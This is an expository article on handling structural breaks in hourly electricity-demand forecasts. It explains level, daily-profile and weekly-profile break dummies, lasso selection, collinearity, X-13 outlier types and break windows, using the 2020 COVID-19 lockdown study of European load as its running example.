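# Modelling structural breaks in time-series forecasts with dummy variables and lasso selection

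## Structural breaks and the forecasting regression they disturb

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters that generate a time series. These parameters determine its average level, its daily or seasonal pattern, and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, treat a break as a permanent change in a model's parameter vector. A break is also called a change point, and the break date is when the change begins. A new rule for setting interest rates can cause a break in inflation, and closing shops, offices and factories can cause one in electricity demand, as it did in much of Europe in March 2020.

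Statistical forecasts extrapolate from past data, and after a structural break much of that data describes conditions that no longer hold. If the forecaster knows what changed and when, one extra term in the model may be enough. Usually the forecaster knows less, for example that something happened around the middle of the month and may have affected mornings more than evenings. One response is to add many possible breaks to the forecasting model and have a selection method discard the ones that the data do not support. *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* (Narajewski and Ziel, 2020) does this for the hourly electricity demand of five countries.

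### How a fall in level spoils the forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a country's hourly electricity load (its total consumption). A time-series regression writes each value as a weighted sum of other known quantities, the regressors, plus an error that they don't explain. The weights are called coefficients, and least squares sets them to minimise the sum of squared errors over the historical sample. One coefficient, the intercept, multiplies no regressor and sets the base level. A dummy variable is a regressor that equals 1 at a chosen set of time points and 0 at all others. If it equals 1 on every Sunday and 0 on every other day, its coefficient measures how far Sundays lie above or below the rest. An autoregressive term is a past value of the series used as a regressor, such as the load an hour ago or at the same hour last week.

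The simplest regression with an autoregressive term is

$$y_t = c + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the load in hour $t$, $c$ the intercept, $\rho$ the coefficient on the previous hour's load and $\varepsilon_t$ the error. Take $c = 20$ and $\rho = 0.8$. Load then hovers around 100, because 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this resting point the equilibrium mean; it equals $c/(1-\rho)$. Now cut the intercept to 18 and leave $\rho$ alone. The equilibrium mean drops to 90, a permanent fall of 10%. Load gets there gradually (98 in the first hour, then 96.4, then 95.1), since each hour still depends on the one before, and after a day it has all but arrived.

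A forecaster who doesn't know about the break keeps using the intercept 20 and the slope 0.8. With load now at 90, the forecast for the next hour is 20 + 0.8 × 90 = 92, which is 2 too high. The forecast is 93.6 for the hour after that and 99.95 for the same hour tomorrow, which is almost the full 10 too high. At a horizon of $h$ hours, the forecast is $(1 - 0.8^h) \times 10$ too high. These errors do not average out over the following weeks, because they all have the same sign.

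Refitting the model only partly corrects the forecasts while old data dominate the sample. Suppose that 90% of the sample predates the break, and that load fluctuates around each of its two levels with a standard deviation of 3. A regression with no term for the break can fit only one equilibrium mean, which least squares estimates at about 99. It also overestimates $\rho$. Around the pooled mean of 99, the variance is 18 (9 from the ordinary fluctuations and 9 from the gap between the levels) and the covariance between neighbouring hours is 16.2 (0.8 × 9 from the fluctuations and 9 from the gap). Their ratio gives an estimated $\rho$ of 0.9, while the true value is 0.8. From a load of 90, the refitted model forecasts 90.9 an hour ahead, which is quite good, and 98.3 a day ahead, which is still more than 8 too high.

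Castle and colleagues describe in general terms how leaving a shift out of the model pulls the estimated lag coefficient towards 1. At exactly 1, the model carries the latest value forward instead of returning to an old average. The higher coefficient can therefore partly offset the misspecification. They use this to explain why a plain autoregression can fit the sample badly yet forecast tolerably well once the shift is some way in the past.

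In France, forecasts did not recover quickly enough during the 2020 lockdown. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tests a generalized additive model, a regression built from smooth curves of its inputs and the type that the electricity company EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. The model was trained on data from the start of 2012 to the end of August 2019. Its average absolute error was 1.39% of load between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, and 4.83% in the month from 16 March. It kept forecasting too much demand, although its regressors included the load of the day before and of the week before. Adding a correction based on the model's own recent errors reduced that month's error only to 4.28%.

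How much a break reduces forecast accuracy depends on which part of the past a method uses. *SynForecast* (2026) tests this on 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each. Each series has two versions that are identical up to a chosen date, after which one has a level shift of three times the series' typical standard deviation. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months. The seasonal naive method, which repeats last year's value for the same month, lost no accuracy unless the break fell within the last year of its data. An exponential smoothing model, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy when the break was six or more months back. A neural network whose input was the latest 18 months lost very little accuracy from earlier breaks but a lot from breaks inside that window. A regression with a long memory and fixed coefficients, such as the one in the French case,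 has no comparable way to discard the old level unless someone adds a term for the break.

### Telling a break from an outlier

An outlier is a value distorted by a one-off event, such as a blackout, a strike or a cup final, after which the series returns to its previous pattern. Florida State University's teaching notes, *Intervention Analysis*, use different dummy variables for outliers and level shifts. The dummy for an outlier equals 1 only at the time of the event, while the dummy for a level shift equals 1 from the event onwards. Eurostat's *Guidance on time-series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* also lists transitory changes, in which the disturbance fades over time.

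With years of data on both sides of the event, choosing between an outlier dummy and a level-shift dummy is mostly easy. The choice is hard near the end of a series and impossible at the last observation, where both dummies are 1 after being 0 at every earlier point, so no statistical method can distinguish them. Ziel and Liu (2016), in *Lasso Estimation for GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*, describe a milder version of the problem, in which the data stop on 31 December and load was low in November and December for no known reason. The drop may have been chance, or appliances may have become permanently more efficient. They call it conservative to assume chance unless the change is large enough for the model to detect. They add that the question hardly matters for a forecast of the next few hours, but a forecast for the whole of next year depends on it.

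The fall in demand of March 2020 lasted far too long to be an outlier, but a good part of it went away, so it was not a fully permanent break either. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) treats it as a "non-persistent structural break", with a dummy for the weeks that contain a lockdown day, which returns to 0 when the lockdown ends. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, found that in one unnamed city the level of demand dropped and the weekly profile changed drastically in March 2020. Consumption then recovered slowly, and peak hours were still below those of earlier years in January 2021. Narajewski and Ziel's term "permanent" changes therefore describes the form of their dummies, which stay switched on to the end of the sample. That sample ends on 15 April 2020,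 in the middle of the lockdowns, so they could not have learned from it which changes would last. They expected demand, in theory, to return slowly to its old volume, and thought some of the new habits might stay.

### Letting all coefficients change, or only some

Once a break has happened, the bluntest remedy is to throw away everything before it and start again. That amounts to assuming that every coefficient changed. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, set out the alternative in a regression with $m$ breaks, and hence $m+1$ regimes:

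$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t \quad \text{in regime } j = 1, \dots, m+1.$$

The regressors in $z_t$ have coefficients $\delta_j$ that take a new value in each regime, while those in $x_t$ have coefficients $\beta$ that stay the same throughout. If $x_t$ is empty, all the coefficients change and the model is one of pure (or full) structural change. Otherwise, the structural change is partial.

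A partial model uses observations from every regime to estimate $\beta$, though only those from regime $j$ bear directly on $\delta_j$. Casini and Perron say this makes its estimates more precise and its tests more powerful. For example, an hourly series of electricity load from 1 January 2016 to 15 April 2020 covers 1,567 days, or about 37,600 hours. Only 46 of those days (1,104 hours, about 3% of the total) fall on or after 1 March 2020. A model fitted only to data from 1 March onwards would have six or seven observations of each hour of the week, and none from Christmas or summer. A partial model can estimate the effects of Christmas and summer from the four earlier years, and use the 46 days only for what seems to have changed.

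The old data no longer affect the estimates of the coefficients that do change, as intended. *Using Predictor Variables*, part of the documentation for SAS's forecasting software, warns that once a model contains a step dummy, the average level before the step has no influence on the forecasts. A forecaster who puts a step in the wrong place, or adds one where nothing happened, therefore throws away good information about the level.

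There is also the opposite risk, of holding constant a coefficient that changed. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, simulated a network of 20 series over 300 periods with two breaks, then estimated it under the false assumption that the intercepts had not changed. The estimated break dates did not move, but the coefficient estimates were distorted. Choosing which coefficients may change is a substantive assumption, and in their example from real data it also affected the estimated break date. In a small model of American output, house prices and the central bank's interest rate, they found a break in 1982 when they let all coefficients change, and in 1985 when they let only the house-price coefficients change.

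### The 2020 study and its baseline

Narajewski and Ziel wanted to know how the shutdowns of spring 2020 had changed electricity demand, both in its overall level and in its pattern over the day and the week. Italian demand usually declines in March and April as the weather turns mild, so comparing raw demand in February and April would overstate the lockdown's effect. They needed a model that captured ordinary seasonal change well enough that the remaining change could plausibly be attributed to the shutdowns.

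They downloaded the actual total load for each of the five most populous countries in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) from the public data platform of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. The data run from 1 January 2016 to 15 April 2020. They aggregated the data to hourly values, filled small gaps by linear interpolation, and modelled each country separately.

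The baseline in the 2020 article is a regression without breaks. The article describes it as very similar to Ziel and Liu's 2016 load model and refers the reader to that paper for technical details. The 2020 article gives no equation, list of lags or count of regressors, so readers have to look these up in the 2016 paper, whose model may differ in places from the later one.

Ziel and Liu built their model for forecasting competitions with American data. It has one equation for load and one for temperature. The load equation combines a time-varying intercept with many past values. It includes load at every lag from 1 to 1,200 hours, a little over seven weeks, and temperature at lags from 1 to 200 hours. Electricity use rises in both cold and hot weather, so a straight line in temperature would fit poorly. The equation therefore also contains terms of the form $\max\{Y, c\}$, which are flat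 below a threshold $c$ and rise above it. For one of the data sets, it uses ten temperature thresholds and six load thresholds, each with 200 lags, which brings the total to 4,600 lagged regressors before any seasonal variation. The temperature equation uses 360 lags of temperature and none of load, since electricity use does not change the weather.

Most of the lag coefficients are constant. Only the intercept and the coefficients on the load 1, 2, 24 and 25 hours earlier may vary with the calendar, through the groups of regressors in this table.

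| What the group describes | Regressors |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 24 |
| Hour of the week | 168 |
| Day of the year | 365 |
| Smooth annual cycle | 6 |
| Slow long-term change | a few, depending on the length of the data |
| Public holidays | 36 for each holiday: the day itself and six hours on either side |
| Daily pattern that changes with the season | 144 |

The dummies for hours and days have an unusual form. An ordinary dummy for the seventh hour of the day equals 1 in that hour only. Ziel and Liu use cumulative dummies: the one for hour $k$ equals 1 from hour $k$ to the end of the day,

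$$B_k(t) = 1 \text{ if } k \le \text{HoD}(t), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where HoD($t$) is the hour of the day from 1 to 24. The coefficient on $B_k$ then measures the change from hour $k-1$ to hour $k$. Suppose the daily profile is 25 during the first six hours, 30 from the seventh to the twenty-second, and 27 in the last two. Ordinary dummies need 24 coefficients to reproduce this. Cumulative dummies need three: 25 at hour 1, +5 at hour 7 and −3 at hour 23. All the others can be zero, which suits an estimator that favours zeros. In an illustration with the weekly pattern of load, Ziel and Liu get by with 80 coefficients where ordinary least squares takes 168, and the two curves are hard to tell apart by eye. With 28 coefficients the fit is visibly too crude, and every day but Sunday gets the same morning.

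Cumulative dummies are less economical when something happens in a single hour. A spike of 5 at hour 19 needs +5 there and −5 at hour 20, where an ordinary dummy would need one coefficient. Perhaps for that reason Ziel later offered his model both kinds, the ordinary ones for effects confined to one hour and the cumulative ones for effects that persist over several. (The cumulative dummies of that later paper run the other way, from the start of the day up to hour $k$, but the idea is the same.)

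The 2016 model has forecast fairly well. Its probabilistic forecasts had an average score of 7.44 (lower is better) over twelve month-ahead tasks, against 7.95 and 8.05 for two standard regressions, though it did clearly worse in October and worse by smaller margins in a few other months. Ziel finished in the top two of 16 teams in a year-ahead competition with an essentially similar version. These results are some evidence of how well the model handles calendar and seasonal effects, but they come from American load data in years without a lockdown, and from a version that included temperature.

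Narajewski and Ziel changed the 2016 equation in at least two ways. They model the logarithm of load instead of load itself, and they leave out temperature. A constant shift in the logarithm is a constant percentage change in load, so a drop of 0.105 multiplies load by 0.9 at every hour, and a night value of 25 falls to 22.5 while a peak of 40 falls to 36. On temperature, they argue that the latest load at 4 pm already reflects how cold the day is, so a temperature forecast for 5 pm adds little, and they report checking that the extra information was negligible in their model. This is convincing for forecasts an hour ahead, but less so for a path simulated over six weeks from 1 March, because after the first day or two the past loads used to compute the path are themselves simulated and no longer reflect the actual weather. They concede something close to this for France, where many homes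 have electric heating and late March was cold.

The rest of the model appears to follow the earlier design. The intercept varies with the hour of the day, the hour of the week, the calendar date, the annual weather cycle and public holidays, including movable ones such as Easter Monday, and the daily cycle can change over the year. The model also uses past load from the last hour back to "the last weeks", with time-varying coefficients for the most recent values only. Narajewski and Ziel estimate all this together with the breaks using the lasso, a form of least squares with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They choose the strength of the penalty with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that weighs fit against the number of coefficients.

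### Why the breaks go into the intercept

Only the lags in this baseline can follow a collapse in demand within a fortnight. The seasonal terms repeat each year. The 2016 model also has long-term terms, which the 2020 article does not mention, but these spread each change over two years because Ziel and Liu did not want a passing dip to be treated as a trend. Narajewski and Ziel therefore add break dummies that shift only the intercept, for the level as a whole, for certain hours of the day and for certain hours of the week. This is what Casini and Perron call partial structural change, since the lag coefficients and the annual and holiday patterns are held fixed.

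The article does not explain why it restricts the break to the intercept, but there are good reasons to do so. The intercept contains the model's daily and weekly profile, so if people get up later, a change in the intercept at 7 am describes it directly. The data would also not support many more break coefficients. If the 2020 model kept all 1,200 load lags of its predecessor, a full break in the lag coefficients would mean estimating 1,200 new values from the 1,104 hours after 1 March. Keeping the lag coefficients the same also makes it easy to estimate what demand would have been without the break, by setting the break coefficients to zero and running the model again.

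But the lag coefficients may have changed too. In the small model with $c = 20$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the equilibrium mean falls from 100 to 90 if the intercept drops to 18, and to about 90 if the intercept stays at 20 and $\rho$ drops to 0.778. Castle and colleagues call the shift direct when it comes from the intercept and induced when it comes from the lag coefficient. A step in the intercept can capture either shift and describe the sample reasonably well. After an induced shift, however, the model still has the wrong dynamics, and they show that its forecasts can be worse than those of a model that ignores the shift. To correct this, they multiply each selected step by the lagged value and add the product as a candidate regressor.

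Data from the same spring give some evidence that the dynamics changed. When Obst and colleagues let all the coefficients of their French model adjust to the lockdown data, only those on past load moved appreciably. These fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for Saturday. The researchers explain that the old model had learned a jump in demand from Sunday to Monday and a fall from Friday to Saturday, and that under lockdown every day looked much like a Saturday. This is a warning against keeping lag coefficients fixed, though perhaps a weaker one than it looks. The researchers adjusted the coefficients by a limited number of gradient steps, which moves the coefficients of large-valued regressors fastest. Unless they had rescaled the data, load in megawatts is tens of thousands of times larger than a dummy. Some of the apparent change in the lag coefficients could therefore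 have been a change in the weekly profile, which Narajewski and Ziel can capture with dummies for the hours of the week.

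## Three kinds of permanent shift written as dummy variables

Narajewski and Ziel describe in words three kinds of shift (at all hours, at certain hours of the day, and at certain hours of the week). They add only that they used "dummies for relevant time sets", so the formulas below are a reconstruction, in notation borrowed from Ziel's other load models.

Let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For a break that starts in hour $\tau$, the dummies are

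$$L_\tau(t) = \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\} \quad \text{(level shift)},$$

$$D_{\tau,h}(t) = \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{HoD}(t) = h\}, \quad h = 1, \dots, 24 \quad \text{(daily-profile shift)},$$

$$W_{\tau,k}(t) = \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{HoW}(t) = k\}, \quad k = 1, \dots, 168 \quad \text{(weekly-profile shift)}.$$

HoD($t$) is the hour of the day, where hour 1 starts at midnight. HoW($t$) is the hour of the week, which Ziel and Liu count from midnight at the start of Sunday. So 7 am is hour 8 of the day, 7 am on Sunday is hour 8 of the week, and 7 am on Monday is hour 32 of the week. With the breaks included, the intercept becomes

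$$\phi_0(t) + \sum_\tau \Big( \alpha_\tau L_\tau(t) + \sum_{h=1}^{24} \beta_{\tau,h} D_{\tau,h}(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{168} \gamma_{\tau,k} W_{\tau,k}(t) \Big),$$

where $\phi_0(t)$ is the baseline intercept with its calendar patterns, and $\tau$ runs over the dates on which a break may start. Each such date adds 1 + 24 + 168 = 193 columns to the regression.

Suppose that a break starts at midnight at the beginning of Saturday 14 March 2020. The level coefficient is −0.10, the coefficient for 7 am is −0.04, the one for 7 am on Sundays is −0.06, and all the others are zero. The three columns then look like this:

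| Time | Level | 7 am | Sunday 7 am | Shift in the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 8 March, 7 am | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday 13 March, 7 pm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday 14 March, 7 am | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Saturday 14 March, 7 pm | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sunday 15 March, 7 am | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Sunday 15 March, 7 pm | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Monday 16 March, 7 am | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |

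The coefficients are additive and the model is in logarithms, so load falls by about 18% at 7 am on Sundays, 13% at 7 am on other days, and 9.5% the rest of the time. These figures exclude the effect of the lagged loads, which carry each shift into later hours.

The amount of data available to estimate each dummy's coefficient varies greatly. Between 14 March and the end of the sample on 15 April, the level dummy equals 1 in 792 hours and the 7 am dummy in 33. The Sunday 7 am dummy equals 1 in only five hours, one of them on Easter Sunday.

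Narajewski and Ziel give the example of 7 am on Sunday in Italy. Load at that hour is usually about 2.5 GWh, or roughly 10%, above its night level, but during the lockdown it was still at the night level. They suggest that people were getting up later. Cancelling a 10% rise takes a shift of about −0.095 at that hour, on top of any shift that also affects the night.

### Shifting a run of hours with one coefficient

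Other changes in Italy covered several hours in a row, such as the flattening of the morning peak between about 8 am and noon. The dummies above need a separate coefficient for each of those hours. The cumulative dummies that Ziel and Liu use for the ordinary daily pattern suggest another coding for the breaks:

$$C_{\tau,h}(t) = \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{HoD}(t) \ge h\}.$$

Each coefficient shifts every hour from $h$ to the end of the day. Lowering load by 0.06 between 8 am and noon takes two coefficients, −0.06 from hour 9 onwards and +0.06 from hour 13 onwards, whereas ordinary dummies would take four coefficients of −0.06. The weekly version replaces hour of the day (HoD) with hour of the week (HoW), and each shift lasts until the end of Saturday.

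The next table counts the coefficients that each coding needs for a shift of equal size at all the hours listed.

| Hours that shift | Ordinary dummies | Cumulative dummies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 am only | 1 | 2 |
| 7 am and 8 am | 2 | 2 |
| 8 am to noon | 4 | 2 |
| 6 pm to midnight | 6 | 1 |
| 10 pm to 5 am | 7 | 3 |
| All of Monday to Friday | 120 | 2 |

Ordinary dummies need one coefficient for every hour that shifts. Cumulative dummies need one each time the size of the shift changes during the day (or week), starting from zero. They need fewer coefficients than ordinary dummies when three or more consecutive hours shift by the same amount. If each of those hours shifts by a different amount, they usually need one more.

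Combining daily and weekly dummies can also reduce the number of coefficients. Suppose the morning peak flattens only on working days. Ordinary weekly dummies need 20 coefficients to model this, and cumulative weekly dummies need ten. The combination needs six, two for a pair of cumulative daily dummies that lowers the morning peak on all seven days and four for two pairs of cumulative weekly dummies that cancel the change on Saturday and Sunday.

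It is unclear which coding Narajewski and Ziel used for the breaks. Cumulative dummies seem likely because their baseline is close to Ziel and Liu's model and "time sets" could mean runs of hours, but Ziel later used both kinds. Either coding can describe any change in the profile, since each cumulative dummy is a sum of ordinary ones and each ordinary dummy is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative ones (the last ordinary dummy is itself cumulative). The choice still matters because a method that favours few coefficients will more readily find changes that its coding can describe with few dummies.

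The level dummy $L_\tau$ is itself a cumulative dummy in calendar time, because it is the sum of the outlier dummies for every hour from $\tau$ onwards. Econometricians call it a step indicator.

### Why least squares has no unique solution

Every hour after the break is exactly one hour of the day and one hour of the week. For a given break date, the 24 daily-profile dummies therefore sum to the level dummy, and so do the 168 weekly-profile dummies. Each daily-profile dummy is also the sum of seven weekly ones, one for each day:

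$$\sum_{h=1}^{24} D_{\tau,h}(t) = L_\tau(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{168} W_{\tau,k}(t), \qquad D_{\tau,h}(t) = \sum_{d=0}^{6} W_{\tau,\,h+24d}(t).$$

At most 168 of the 193 columns are linearly independent, so at least 25 are redundant. This exact collinearity gives least squares infinitely many solutions. For example, adding any number to the level coefficient and subtracting it from all 24 daily coefficients leaves every fitted value the same. A uniform fall of 0.10 can therefore appear as a level coefficient of −0.10 alone, as 24 daily coefficients of −0.10 alone, or as a level coefficient of +1 with 24 daily coefficients of −1.10. More data would not help to choose between them. Cumulative coding is more obviously collinear, because $C_{\tau,1}$ is identical to the level dummy.

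The usual remedy is to remove columns. X-13ARIMA-SEATS (X-13), the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program, does this when it removes the recurring yearly pattern from official statistics. Twelve dummies for the calendar months always add up to one, so their effects can't be separated from the overall level. X-13 can replace them with 11 contrasts. The January contrast, for instance, is 1 in January, −1 in December and 0 in the other months.

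Contrasts give least squares a unique solution, but they work badly with a selection method. With the full set of dummies, a fall of 0.12 at 7 am and no change at any other hour can be described by one coefficient of −0.12. With a level dummy and 23 hourly contrasts, the same change needs 24 non-zero coefficients: −0.005 for the level (the average shift over the day), −0.115 for the 7 am contrast, and +0.005 for each of the other 22 contrasts to bring its hour back to zero.

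The redundant columns are therefore useful because either a level shift or a change in one hour can be described with few coefficients. Ziel and Liu keep all 24 hour-of-day and all 168 hour-of-week regressors in their baseline and use the lasso to handle the overlap, since its penalty favours solutions with few, small coefficients.

The overlap also affects how to read the results. If load stays the same between 7 pm and 11 pm but falls by 0.10 at every other hour, the shortest description with ordinary dummies is a level shift of −0.10 and four evening coefficients of +0.10. Those positive coefficients mean that the general fall did not extend to the evening, not that people used more electricity then. To find the change at a given hour, a reader has to add up all the coefficients that apply to it.

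### Temporary and gradual changes

None of these dummies ever switches off. To describe a shift that ends, the model needs a second dummy with a coefficient of the opposite sign:

$$\mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau_1\} - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau_2\} = \mathbf{1}\{\tau_1 \le t < \tau_2\}.$$

If the coefficients are −0.10 and +0.10, load returns to its old level at $\tau_2$, but if the second is only +0.06, load stays 0.04 lower. A second dummy can end a profile shift in the same way, so two dummies for 7 am on Sunday can describe a late start that lasts eight weeks.

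*Robust Monitoring of Time Series with Application to Fraud Detection* (2017) compares several methods on series with level shifts and outliers. It notes that X-13 fits each run of consecutive outliers with such a pair, placing one level shift at the start of the run and another after it ends. In one example, X-13 kept seven level shifts and one single-point outlier.

X-13 also has a regressor for a temporary level shift, which equals 1 between two user-specified dates and 0 outside them. It needs one coefficient instead of two, but it forces the series to return to exactly its old level. It would also be awkward as a candidate when the dates are unknown. If a shift can start at the beginning of any of 46 days, there are 46 possible level dummies. If it can also end at any later one of those 46 points, there are 1,035 possible temporary shifts. The number of candidates grows by the same factor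 for each hour of the day and of the week.

Different sets of dummies can describe the same path. The Census Bureau warns that two level shifts in consecutive periods have exactly the same effect as an outlier and a level shift that both start in the first of those periods. The choice still matters in seasonal adjustment, because X-13 assigns outliers to the irregular part of the series and level shifts to the trend. A forecast from given coefficients would be the same either way.

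Level dummies approximate a gradual change with a series of steps. Narajewski and Ziel found that Italian load fell quite smoothly after non-essential shops closed and took a couple of days to settle, perhaps because some businesses kept running for a few days. If the intercept falls in a straight line by 0.12 over four days, a single level dummy placed halfway is wrong by up to 0.06. Two steps of −0.06 reduce the largest error to 0.03, and four steps of −0.03 reduce it to 0.015. Several break dates selected within one week may therefore describe a single event with a gradual effect. Some smooth changes in load need only one step, because the lagged loads in the model already spread a sudden shift in the intercept over the following hours.

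If the dates of a gradual shift are known, a ramp can model it with one coefficient instead of one for each step of a staircase. In X-13, a ramp is a regressor that rises in a straight line between two dates and is constant before and after them. The user must supply both dates because X-13's automatic search does not cover ramps.

### Interventions and seasonal outliers

Statisticians have put steps and pulses into time-series models at least since Box and Tiao's work on intervention analysis in 1975. The method estimates the effect of an event such as a strike, an advertising campaign or a new environmental rule. The textbook chapter *Intervention Analysis Models and Outlier Detection* begins with the case in which the analyst knows when the event took place, and turns to detection later. The event enters as a pulse or a step, and a transfer function then turns this input into an effect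 that can build up or fade. A simple version is

$$e_t = \delta\, e_{t-1} + \omega\, \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\},$$

where $e_t$ is the effect at time $t$. With $\omega = -2$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the effect is −2 in the first period, −3.6 in the second and −4.88 in the third, and it eventually reaches −10. Two parameters describe a smooth change that would take many steps to imitate. But $\delta$ multiplies past values of an effect that nobody observes, so the analyst cannot estimate it as one more coefficient in a linear regression. It would be hard to offer a lasso thousands of such effects with a free $\delta$ for each. The Census Bureau recommends a compromise for X-13, which lacks these dynamic effects: a short sequence of outliers, level shifts and ramps often approximates them reasonably well, at the cost of a parameter or two.

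Load followed the same path of −2, −3.6 and −4.88 in the earlier example, where the intercept fell from 20 to 18 and the coefficient on the previous hour's load was 0.8. The two models agree there because $\delta$ happens to equal that coefficient. In a transfer function, $\delta$ can take its own value, so load may respond faster or slower to the event than to an ordinary disturbance. The effect of a dummy in Narajewski and Ziel's intercept has to build up through the same lag coefficients that apply to everything else in the model.

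X-13 puts its dummies in a different place. Its model is

$$y_t = \sum_i \beta_i x_{it} + z_t,$$

where the $x_{it}$ are the dummies and other regressors, and only the remainder $z_t$ depends on its own past. A level shift then reaches its full size at once, and its coefficient is that size. For the same final fall of 10, the coefficient would be −10 in X-13's model and −2 in the intercept of the autoregression. Anyone who compares published break coefficients needs to know which kind of model they come from.

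X-13 also codes the level shift differently, as −1 before the break and 0 from the break onwards. This equals $L_\tau(t) - 1$, so the fit is the same in a model with an unrestricted intercept. The Census Bureau prefers this coding because it makes the regression's average level in the forecasts match the most recent level of the series. The choice matters when estimating what would have happened without the break. Setting the break coefficient to zero continues the old level under the 0-then-1 coding, as Narajewski and Ziel's comparison requires, but extends the new level back over the whole past under X-13's coding.

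For a long time the standard outlier types were additive outliers, innovative outliers (unusual shocks that then pass through the model's dynamics), level shifts and transitory changes. None of these was a counterpart to a profile shift or could describe a change in the seasonal pattern, so Kaiser Remiro and Maravall introduced the seasonal level shift in *Seasonal outliers in time series*. The Bundesbank had found that the patterns of some months in German retail trade moved differently from the rest, and Kaiser and Maravall set out to solve this problem in *An Application of TRAMO-SEATS*.

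A seasonal outlier is a permanent change in one month or quarter, much as a daily-profile shift is a permanent change at one hour. X-13's version also moves all the other months slightly in the opposite direction, so that the changes add up to zero over the year. If December falls by 0.11, each of the other 11 months rises by 0.01. This separates changes in the seasonal pattern from changes in the level, as seasonal adjustment requires. Narajewski and Ziel's daily-profile shift, in the form given here, doesn't adjust the other hours, so a fall of 0.12 at 7 am also lowers the day's average by 0.005.

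Automatic detection is still less common for seasonal outliers than for the older types. X-13, which *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) calls the current standard in seasonal adjustment, searches for additive outliers, level shifts and temporary changes, but it includes seasonal outliers only if the user specifies them. JDemetra+ can detect seasonal outliers automatically, though its documentation, *User-defined outliers*, describes this as an option the user has to switch on.

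When the whole seasonal pattern changes, X-13 users can estimate a complete second set of seasonal coefficients for the period before a chosen date. *Seasonal breaks*, a tutorial for users of X-13, applies these change-of-regime regressors to Chinese imports, with a break in January 2000. The monthly coefficients imply that before 2000 December imports were about 64% above those of a typical month, and January imports about 32% below. From 2000 onwards the figures were 7% above and 6% below. The tutorial speculates that customs receipts had previously entered the statistics at the end of the year. (Its summary table gives the early period's differences as post-2000 coefficients, and its December values do not match the other 11 months. The figures here follow the Census Bureau's definitions.)

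This approach estimates 11 differences even if the pattern changed in only some months. In the Chinese series, only the January and February differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, though the program does not test December separately. With eight years of data before the break and 23 after it, the unnecessary coefficients do little harm. For hourly load, the same approach would require a level shift and 167 contrasts for the hours of the week, each estimated from a handful of observations from the spring of 2020.

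## Restricting the dates on which a break may occur

Every date on which a break may start adds columns to the regression, so the modeller has to decide which dates to allow. Narajewski and Ziel allow breaks only after 1 March 2020, because the coronavirus had not yet spread widely in Europe by then. The range of permitted dates is called the break window, and theirs covers the last 46 days of a 1,567-day sample. The lasso selects from the candidate breaks, which are the dummies for breaks that start within this window.

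### How many candidates the window leaves

The article does not give the spacing of the permitted dates, so this count is a reconstruction. If a break can start in any of the window's 1,104 hours, with 193 columns for each starting hour, there are 213,072 columns, but most are copies. A dummy for 7 am on Sundays that starts on a Monday is identical to one that starts the next day, because both first equal 1 on the following Sunday. Each hour of the day occurs 46 times in the window, which leaves 24 × 46 = 1,104 distinct daily-profile dummies. By the same reasoning, there are 1,104 distinct weekly-profile dummies, and the 1,104 level dummies bring the total to 3,312.

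| Breaks may start | Level | Daily profile | Weekly profile | Total in the window | Total from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In any hour | 1,104 | 1,104 | 1,104 | 3,312 | 112,824 |
| At any midnight | 46 | 1,104 | 1,104 | 2,254 | 76,783 |
| At the start of any Sunday | 7 | 168 | 1,104 | 1,279 | 43,160 |

With hourly starting dates, the window cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 34. Without it, there would be three times as many break dummies as observations. Ziel and Liu fit their model with an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of entries in the regression matrix, so the window reduces computation by a similar factor. Stored in full at eight bytes per entry, the break columns would take up about 1 GB with the window and 34 GB without it.

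With fewer candidates, a method is also likely to select fewer breaks by chance. If its false selection rate, the share of irrelevant candidates it keeps, were one in a thousand, it would keep about three spurious breaks from the window and 113 from the whole sample. The lasso's rate isn't fixed, so this example gives only a rough idea of the gain.

Tests for breaks have the same problem. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) recommends a simple test for a brief disturbance whose date is known in advance, as it may be for the COVID-19 recession. The test checks whether the squared error at that date exceeds, say, 95% of the squared errors at other dates. If a forecaster didn't know the date and applied this check to each of 46 days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 90%, assuming the days were independent. The usual tests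 for a break at an unknown date account for this search, and their critical values depend on the range of dates searched, as Casini and Perron point out.

### Keeping breaks out of earlier springs

The baseline uses four earlier springs to estimate how demand ordinarily changes in March and April. If breaks could also start in those years, a pair of level shifts might account for an unusually cold March in 2018, and the annual terms would then describe only the remaining variation.

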